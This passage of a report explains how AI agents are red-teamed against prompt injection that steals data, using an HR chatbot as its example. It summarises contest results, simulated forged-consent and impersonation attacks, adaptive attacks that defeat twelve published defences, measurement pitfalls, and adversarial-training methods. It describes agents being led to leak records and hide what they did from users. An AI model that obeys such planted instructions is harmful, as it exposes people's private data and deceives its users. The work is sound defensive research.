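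During the attacks, the red team logs every prompt, tool call, model version and setting so that others can repeat what worked. The blue team records whether an alarm went off, how long it took, and what would have stopped the data from leaving. It then traces each leak to its cause. At Microsoft, the red team only finds weaknesses, and the product teams develop the fixes. The best fix may be outside the model. For example, if the chatbot retrieved a file that the employee had no reason to see, correcting the file's permissions is more reliable than instructing the model not to reveal the contents.

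Finally, the red team tries the original attack and several variations many times each, because a model can resist once by chance. It also sends ordinary requests, such as questions about leave, to check that the chatbot still answers them, since refusing them all would limit leaks but make the chatbot useless.

Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of attack and repair a "break-fix cycle", which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. Purple teaming combines attack and defence continually, so the blue team does not have to wait for a report at the end of each round. A defender who sees that an alarm missed an attack can change its rule the same afternoon and have the attacker try again. Bullwinkel and colleagues think purple teaming may do more than a single round of testing to make attacks harder, because a repair can introduce new weaknesses. However, the defenders get to know the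 attackers' habits, so occasional tests by unfamiliar attackers are still useful.

### What Microsoft's team found

Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Academic research has focused heavily on attacks calculated from a model's internal values, but these usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Microsoft's testers had more success combining several ordinary weaknesses. In one operation, they got an application to reveal details of its internal functions, then used planted content to make it write and run code that extracted private user data. Testing the model alone would probably not have exposed this attack.

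Some weaknesses were in the software around the model. One video-processing application relied on an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a malicious file to reach the company's internal resources. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that nobody can make such systems completely secure. They say developers must assume that a model can leak any private information in its input if that input also includes untrusted content. They therefore aim to make an attack cost more than the data is worth. Their account is a company's description of its own work, and it does not report how often operations found leaks of personal data or how many fixes kept working.

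### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Public competitions provide the numbers missing from Microsoft's account. The security company Gray Swan has run several. One attracted more than two million attempts and produced about 60,000 policy violations, including leaks of personal information, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Gray Swan ran a later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times.

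Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one part of what the agent would read, such as an email, a comment in computer code or a section of a web page. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. In one scenario, the agent had to check an inbox for urgent messages, and the participant had to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit that email from its summary.

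In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden, because users tend to look only at an agent's final reply and have no reason to intervene if it summarizes the work as normal. A program verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply on whether it concealed both the attack and the action. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

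Attackers succeeded against every model at least some of the time, including in 8.5 per cent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates cover the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and exclude four from a preliminary round. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.82 per cent), followed by agents that operated a computer (3.13 per cent) and agents that wrote code (2.51 per cent). An HR chatbot with access to a mailbox would belong to the tool-using group.

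The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company therefore cannot assume its chatbot is safe just because nobody has studied it.

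The contest made success easier than it would normally be. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers would often have to guess. The organisers also had the developers' separate filters turned off. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message. Other features of the contest lowered the rates. Participants could not build up an attack over several turns, and attempts that nobody submitted for judging counted as failures. Of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted, 12.8 per cent succeeded. The organisers judged each attack only once, and some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

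The contest also tested other harmful actions, such as hiding an email or adding a back door to code, so its rates do not measure how often an attacker could steal personal data. Opus 4.5's 0.5 per cent is also not the chance that a determined attacker would succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack worked on the same model 4.7 per cent of the time, rising to 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100.

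### Simulated attackers and defenders

Zhang and Yang used language models as both attacker and defender. In each simulation, one agent gives private information to the defender, and the attacker tries to get the defender to pass it on. The three agents communicate through imitation versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. Another model checks each of the defender's actions for leaked details, and its results matched those of human reviewers on 98.5 per cent of a sample of 200.

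The attacker and defender improve in turn. While the defender's instructions stay fixed, a language model analyzes earlier simulations and rewrites the attacker's instructions to cause more leakage. It develops 30 versions in parallel and shares the most successful results among them. The attacks then stay fixed while the model searches for a single set of defensive instructions that works against all of them.

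The researchers measure success by "leak velocity", which gives earlier leaks higher scores. If the defender reveals an item in its *l*-th action, the item scores 1 − log *l* / log (*l* + 1). The score is 1 for the first action, about 0.37 for the second and 0.21 for the third, and an item that never leaks scores zero. The leak velocity is the average over all items and simulations, so a figure of 42 per cent does not mean that 42 per cent of the items leaked.

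| Attack | Defence | Five scenarios used in the search | 100 other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General instruction to protect privacy | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Forged consent and false urgency | General instruction to protect privacy | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Forged consent and false urgency | Ask the person concerned to confirm | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonating the person concerned | Ask the person concerned to confirm | 42.2% | 17.6% to 32.4% |
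| Impersonating the person concerned | Verify the sender's identity at every step | 7.1% | 2.9% to 4.9% |

*Average leak velocity at each stage. The higher figures in the last column come from attacks adapted with guidance from the most successful examples.*

The first attacker asked directly for the information. This rarely worked in the five scenarios used for the search, which the researchers had chosen because they leaked little at the start. The improved attacker claimed that the person concerned had agreed and that the matter was urgent. The defender learned to ask that person for confirmation, and the attacker responded by sending a false confirmation in the person's name from its own account. Zhang and Yang think this trick would never fool a human. The final defence follows a fixed sequence of checks, verifies who sent each message and contacts the person concerned if necessary.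 The researchers found no further attack that significantly increased the leakage.

The attacks transferred to other models more reliably than the defences. Forged consent produced leak velocities of 39 to 69 per cent in five models that were not used in the search. Against impersonation, moving from the second defence to the third reduced leakage from 6.8 per cent to zero in GPT-4.1 and from 17.1 to 2.4 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made almost no difference in GPT-4.1 nano and gpt-oss-20B, and Qwen3-32B leaked slightly more. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models cannot follow such detailed instructions. A company that switches to a cheaper model would therefore have to test its defences again.

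In a small trial outside the simulation, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 access to a live Outlook account through OpenAI's Atlas browser. The impersonation attack obtained a person's mental-health diagnosis in three of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the weakness can occur in a real product. The study looked only for better instructions to the model. An application builder could also have an ordinary program compare the sender's address with the one on record, which does not depend on the model's judgement.

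### What developers reported in 2026

Newer models have done better in tests like the Arena. Developers publish many of these results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds another application on the same model would need its own test.

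Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a low success rate for a fixed attack is poor evidence of how well a model will resist an attacker who adapts. Reflection first tested Beam, its openly available model, with one fixed hidden message. The attack worked in 3.1 per cent of 949 cases in one test environment and 3.6 per cent of 560 in another. A short standing instruction to ignore commands in retrieved content reduced these figures to 0.3 per cent and zero. Gray Swan then tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but with repeated attempts Shade found a working attack in most scenarios across prompt injection and three other areas.

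Privacy is a small part of this testing. Outside testers spent 1,500 hours on 13 kinds of harm that Beam might cause, including privacy violations, and Reflection used the failures they found in further training. Its account gives no success rate for privacy. In a separate set of written conversations, Beam refused or redirected 87.8 per cent of harmful requests concerning privacy. That test covers users who want help invading someone's privacy and does not show whether Beam would leak records from a company's document store.

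Disclosure also varies between companies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 includes scores on prompt injection tests, but VentureBeat points out that it does not show how attack success rates change with repeated attempts.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies and governments present red teaming as an answer to every risk of AI, they come close to security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises from the first years of generative AI, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early Claude models. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whatever was easiest to break. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output. There was no standard for reporting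 repairs, so outsiders often could not tell whether a developer had solved the problems.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that a red team can adjust what it counts as a threat to suit its own safety preferences, which lets a company point to red teaming whenever people worry about its products. An HR supplier could, for instance, test its chatbot thoroughly for offensive language but never check whether one employee can read another's file.

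Research has had a similar imbalance. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms on which people disagree, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms classed in the survey as unacceptable in any context, such as revealing private information. Personal data only partly fits the second category, because some recipients are entitled to it. Still, judging by these counts, red-team researchers seem to have paid relatively little attention to privacy.

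Feffer and colleagues want to keep red teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including how much risk is acceptable, who will fix the problems and how to tell whether the fixes work. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism but defend red teaming as a way to discover new kinds of failure. They would use standardised tests to compare models.

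Other replies accept much of the criticism but disagree about the remedy. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concedes that red teaming is not a complete solution and calls for large public programmes with outside testers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says current work focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and would involve managers, lawyers and risk specialists. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) would make AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity, which has more mature methods for testing whole systems.

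The charge is convincing when a company cites an exercise as proof that its product is safe, but much weaker when the exercise leads to repairs and the red team tests them. The Arena answers part of the complaint about secrecy, because it published success rates for named models and gave the attacks to their developers. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre helped publish the results, regards such competitions as a unique way to assess security under attack. The complaint about consequences is still persuasive, because Reflection released Beam even though Shade had found working attacks in most scenarios. An employer can be stricter and withhold access to the mailbox until the chatbot passes red-team testing.

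### What red teams tend to miss

An exercise focused on attackers can miss leaks that happen during ordinary work. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents for such leaks, as reported in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). According to a later account by Singapore AISI (2026), the 12 tasks included onboarding new employees. The agents had to recognise sensitive data, such as passwords, and distinguish internal from external audiences.

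According to *Agents that complete the task can still leak*, a newsletter from the AI vendor TinyFish, the institutes ran 660 trials. The best model met about 84 per cent of the safety criteria on average, but only 40 per cent of its trials were both fully correct and fully safe. The weakest model had no such trials. Some failures were mistakes in the work rather than leaks, so the leakage rate is lower than these figures might suggest. But agents did leak sensitive data even when their standing instructions explained how to handle it.

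Specialised teams also miss the parts of a system outside their expertise. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites a review which found that cybersecurity teams covered the stages of an attack better than AI teams, but found no paper describing a cybersecurity team exploiting an AI component. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention an attack that reconstructed encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the tokens. Adversarial prompting would not have revealed it, because it used no weakness in the model. When agents work in groups, personal data can also leak in the messages they exchange, even if it never appears in the final answer. *AgentLeak* (2026) is a benchmark for these leaks.

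Testing in only one language or one department leaves other gaps. In 2026, participants from 14 countries tested AI applications for data leakage in English and in regional languages of Asia and the Pacific. A summary published with Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from another contest and finds that many rely on a form of persuasion that works in unrelated applications. An attack that works on an expenses assistant may therefore also work on an HR chatbot, even if each has passed its own department's tests.

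Short exercises are also unlikely to catch slow aggregation, where a colleague might ask one harmless question a week and gradually work out why someone is absent. A red team that attacks only the company's own chatbot learns nothing about staff uploads to outside services, the cause of the New South Wales breach.

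## How to judge a defence against attackers who adapt

Companies often cite a single number to show that a defence works, such as 99 per cent of prompt injections blocked. That number means little unless they also say who attacked the defence, what the attackers knew and how many times they could try.

The easiest test is a static one, which replays a fixed list of attacks, many known to have worked on earlier models. A defence may do well on this test because its developer tuned it on similar examples, but a real attacker whose email fails can reword it and send another. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests of whether a malicious email can make an agent disclose sensitive information, and explains that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible the agent is.

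In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel bookings and workplace chat while some of the content it reads contains hidden instructions. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without any added defence. An adaptive attack, which changed in response to failures, worked in 75 per cent of test cases. A company that added a filter to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the standard attack would have seen every attempt fail, but would not have learned whether the filter helped.

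### Knowledge, access and number of tries

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, a principle associated with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Knowing the design helped attackers get past MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since the user's request cannot have caused them. Attacks on an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95 per cent when the attacker knew its design.

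Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may see the model's weights and internal calculations, its outputs with their probabilities, or its outputs alone. If an employer builds an HR chatbot on a model that anyone can download, attackers can study the same weights. They may still get little feedback from the chatbot, because a job applicant who sends it a malicious email cannot normally see what it does next. However, the applicant can practise on another system first. In the contest that *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes, 15 to 50 per cent of attacks also worked on other models.

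The number of tries includes both practice attempts and attempts on the live system. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They consider a defence insecure if it fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. An employer may reasonably care about the effort as well. When attacks succeeded, they typically took 13 queries against an undefended agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 46 when a detector called PIGuard screened its input. The extra queries offer some protection if the blue team notices the first few failed attempts.

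### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four families of attack, all of which repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and build on whatever came closest to working:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change.
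- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, here with up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each defence. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

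| Defence | Method | What the attacker had to achieve | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Make an agent carry out a planted action | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | Planted action | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by automated search | Obtain harmful help | 98% |
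| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Obtain harmful help | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Make the model write a chosen phrase | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Planted action | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate model flags suspicious content | Planted action | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate model flags suspicious content | Planted action | 94% |
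| Model Armor | Separate model flags suspicious content | Planted action | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate model flags suspicious content | Planted action | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key after reading the content | Make the model do a different task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | Planted action | 89% |

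*Percentages are shares of test cases, not of attempts. Tests with planted actions used Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.*

Meta-SecAlign shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5 per cent when they ran the standard attack. Their own search attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The model had learned to resist attacks like those it saw in training, but this resistance did not extend to new ones. Developers have since tried to fix this by generating new attacks during training.

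Many successful attacks looked like routine office instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless content. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with it switched on, compared with 74 per cent without it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

People were the most successful attackers. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favoured people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

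Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original benchmark, and they caution against comparing the figures, so the table does not rank the defences. Only some of the tests bear on personal data. Tricking a model into writing a particular phrase exposes no personal data, and the AgentDojo results do not separate data theft from other actions prompted by planted instructions, such as sending an innocuous email. The researchers also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted content, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the selected scenarios. Those defences suit only a limited range of tasks, but the study provides no evidence that they fail.

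Some models were also harder to attack than the table suggests. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the defence. The researchers expected a larger budget to raise these figures, but did not test this.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for the probability that at least one of *k* extraction attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, also applies to prompt injection if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability *p*.

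In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attackers succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5 per cent against the least resistant. For 100 independent attempts, the formula gives:

- 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or a 39 per cent chance of at least one success at 0.5 per cent per attempt.
- 1 − 0.915¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9999, or more than 99.9 per cent at 8.5 per cent per attempt.

With 1,000 attempts, even the lower rate would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. A rate that seems negligible for one email may therefore be unacceptable for a mailbox that receives hundreds of emails from strangers every week.

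Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because some cases are much harder than others. If an attack always worked in five cases out of 100 and never in the other 95, its success rate would stay at 5 per cent however often the attacker tried. If it instead had a 5 per cent chance of working on each attempt in every case, it would work at least once in 99 per cent of cases within 100 attempts. More generally, when the same attack is repeated and the cases differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the number of cases in which the attack will eventually work.

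Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can make the next one better. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker did badly against Data Sentinel at first, found a few examples that partly worked, and then improved rapidly. A blue team can also interrupt the sequence by blocking a sender after the first suspicious email. The formula shows why a single-attempt rate is not enough, but only a test with repeated attempts can show how quickly a particular system fails.

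The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through the screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

Many failed attacks are evidence only that similar attacks will fail. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant built on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the success rate would be below 0.05 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But this estimate does not cover more skilled attackers, and Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful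 attack could do irreversible damage.

### When people stop finding weaknesses

By autumn 2026, the human attacks that had worked well a year earlier were becoming less useful as a test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) suggest that human red teaming may be close to saturation, meaning that it finds too few weaknesses to distinguish one strong model from another. Attacks taken from the Arena succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These attacks were developed against other models, so the result does not show how well people would do if they attacked the new ones afresh.

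The researchers built a stronger automated attacker from 16 agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes, studied one another's best attempts and had up to 320 tries in total for each test case. In each of 100 invented tasks, they had to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one example, a user books a tutoring session and the attack makes the agent record blood-pressure and heart-rate readings.

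| Model under attack | Successful within 150 tries | Successful within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

*Share of 100 test cases in which the attack succeeded, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. The report gives the share resisted, which is 100 per cent minus these figures.*

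The attacker's ability made a large difference. In the main comparison, agents running on any of the three Gemini Flash models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. With Argon itself as the attacker, they succeeded in 13 of the 100 cases. A developer who had tested only with the weaker attackers would have reported that Argon resisted every attack. An unchanged model can therefore become less secure over time because attackers get access to better models.

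These figures do not measure how often someone could steal personal data from a Gemini product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safety classifiers and the other protections outside the Gemini models. They also deliberately chose mostly harmless actions, to test whether a model follows planted instructions separately from whether it recognises a dangerous request. A model might refuse to send out medical records even if it would log a false heart rate. But attackers can sometimes combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one.

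A smaller test left Google's outside protections on. It used Gemini 3.6 Flash, 80 AgentDojo cases, a different attacking model and at most 25 queries, and the attack succeeded in six cases, or 7.5 per cent. The two tests also differed in their tasks, attacker and number of tries, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between 7.5 and 99 per cent is due to the protections. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on training the model.

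### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Much of their evidence concerns jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules, but the same problems affect privacy tests.

In one published comparison, a jailbreak method had a success rate of 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent, but the first had 392 chances per request and the second had one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent an older model, Llama 2 7B, the same undisguised harmful requests 50 times each. At a setting that made its answers very random, the model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests.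 Many specialised jailbreaks had lower reported success rates against this model, though those results came from a different judge.

An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or agents. In the contest described in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, about 3 per cent of attempts caused a policy violation, yet every agent failed at least once. A supplier could truthfully say either that its agent resisted about 97 per cent of attacks or that attackers defeated it. Even rates that count the same thing can involve different amounts of effort by the attacker. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard measure counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole query budget, and proposes a score that gives less credit to slower attacks.

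The method of deciding whether an attack succeeded is another source of error. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into less widely used languages. Keyword matching, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0 per cent. When a language model also judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

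Language models also make mistakes when they judge whether an attack succeeded. If a judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and counts a share *f* of failures as successes, and the true success rate is *a*, the expected measured success rate is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Suppose that half of the attacks on each system succeed, and that the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. If *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 for one system, and *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 for the other, their measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent respectively.

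This problem is worst at the low success rates that developers like to report. If 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly counts 1 per cent of failed attacks as successes, most of the reported successes will be false.

Evaluators also differ in what they count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 30 per cent did not define harm. They then applied eight evaluators to the same answers from two models. The measured rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One evaluator often flagged refusals as harmful, mostly when the request was about bombs or weapons.

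An automated attacker may learn to exploit the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times without exposing a real weakness, so the team checked its successful attacks by hand. Tests with personal data have an advantage because searching for canaries requires no judgment about harm, although the search misses paraphrases.

### A checklist for reading a claimed result

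1. **What did the attacker have to achieve?** A test in which an agent sends a harmless email may say little about whether it would send out a salary file. The strongest evidence for an HR chatbot comes from invented personnel records reaching someone who should not have them.
2. **What is the percentage a share of?** It could be attempts, test cases or whole systems. Without the unit, the figure cannot be interpreted.
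3. **Could the attackers adapt?** They should have known how the defence worked, seen the results of earlier attempts and had time to use both. A result from a fixed list is mainly useful for catching old weaknesses that have returned.
4. **How many tries did they have?** Look for rates after one, ten and 100 attempts, and compare defences only at the same number.
5. **Who attacked, and when?** A test with last year's model as the attacker may be out of date. Skilled people and automated attackers can find different weaknesses.
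6. **Which protections were on?** A result for a model alone neither credits nor tests the filters and permissions around it. The setting should also match the intended use. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a single-attempt rate of 7.03 per cent in coding, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards, and much higher rates in a browser.
7. **What happened without the defence?** If the same attack also fails on an unprotected system, the test says nothing about what the defence adds.
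8. **Who decided what counted as a success?** The report should describe the rule, say how often the judge agreed with people, and give its error rate separately for each system.
9. **How many cases were there?** Anthropic's result for Opus 5 in a browser, which The Decoder reported as zero successes in 129 scenarios, is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the scenarios are a random sample of real use.
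10. **Did the system still do its job?** The result should include the share of ordinary tasks completed with the defence on.

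## Adversarial training against hidden instructions that steal data

If adversarial training works, an HR chatbot will ignore a malicious instruction in a job applicant's email even when a filter has let the email through. Three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on such training. Researchers have since trained models on stronger and more varied attacks and changed the formula that determines what a model learns from each attack.

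### The training loop

Most versions of the method combine six steps, though early ones used only fixed attacks.

1. The developer separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. The HR officer's request goes into one labelled section of the prompt and the applicant's email into another. Ordinary software adds the labels, so nothing in the email can change them.
2. People or programs write attacks, and the developer inserts them into the untrusted section. One might tell the model to send the salary file to an outside address.
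3. The developer pairs each attack with the reply the model should have given, usually its own answer to the same request without the attack. A refusal would be the wrong lesson, because the officer still needs the applications summarised.
4. A training program adjusts the weights to make the wanted reply more likely.
5. The developer attacks the updated model and trains it on whatever still works.
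6. Finally, the developer gives the model ordinary tasks to check that it still does them well.

### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old weakness in the telephone network. Early payphones sent commands and speech over the same line. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce a command tone, so callers could use it to get free calls. The lasting solution was to send commands over a separate channel.

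StruQ does something similar for language models. A program places the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by special markers, and deletes any imitation markers from the data. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples whose data section contained an extra instruction that the model had to ignore. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate of TAP, which uses a language model to refine attacks in a branching search, from 97 to 9 per cent, but that of GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations, only from 97 to 58 per cent.

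StruQ trained the model only on the wanted reply to each example. SecAlign, published in 2025, added an unwanted reply and trained the model to prefer the wanted one. Meta-SecAlign applied this preference training to agents later that year. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on all three methods and on their successor, SecPO, which appeared in October 2026.

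Meta-SecAlign creates its training examples automatically, without human labelling, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecPO*. It starts with an instruction and some accompanying data, picks a second instruction at random from the same collection, and inserts it at the start or end of the data. The wanted reply is the undefended model's answer to the first instruction alone, and the unwanted reply is its answer to the second. Most of the inserted instructions are harmless, so the model has to learn to ignore instructions because they appear in the data, whether or not they look dangerous.

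This recipe inserts the instructions using only a few fixed templates, which helps to explain why adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign still succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

### How preference training scores a reply

Meta-SecAlign uses a standard formula, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards the model for making the wanted reply more likely and the unwanted reply less likely, compared with a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the undefended model, and is meant to stop the trained model from changing so much that it loses its other skills.

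Let *x* be the input with the attack in it, *w* the wanted reply and *u* the unwanted one. *P* is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and *R* is the probability that the reference model gives it. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ(*m*), where *m* = β × [log(*P*(*w* | *x*) / *R*(*w* | *x*)) − log(*P*(*u* | *x*) / *R*(*u* | *x*))]

The function σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *m* rises. The setting β controls how closely the model must stay to the reference.

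The problem is that the reference model itself obeys injected instructions. Chen and colleagues point out that DPO therefore holds the trained model close to the behaviour it is supposed to unlearn. Ideally, a model would respond to an injected email exactly as the undefended model responds to a clean one. No such model exists, but the developer inserted the attack and so still has the clean version, *c*. SecPO gives that version to the reference model and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged:

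*m* = β × [log(*P*(*w* | *x*) / *R*(*w* | *c*)) − log(*P*(*u* | *x*) / *R*(*u* | *c*))]

Suppose an HR officer asks the chatbot to summarise the day's applications, and one applicant's email contains an instruction to send out the salary file. The wanted reply is the summary, and the unwanted reply is the tool call that sends the file. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model always does one or the other. The undefended model sends the file 90 per cent of the time when it reads the injected email, and 1 per cent of the time when it reads the clean version. With β at 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the two formulas give these results at three points in training:

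| Chance that the model in training sends the file | *m* with DPO | Push with DPO | *m* with SecPO | Push with SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (start of training) | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.68 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

*Invented probabilities. The push is σ(−m), which scales how strongly this example changes the weights.*

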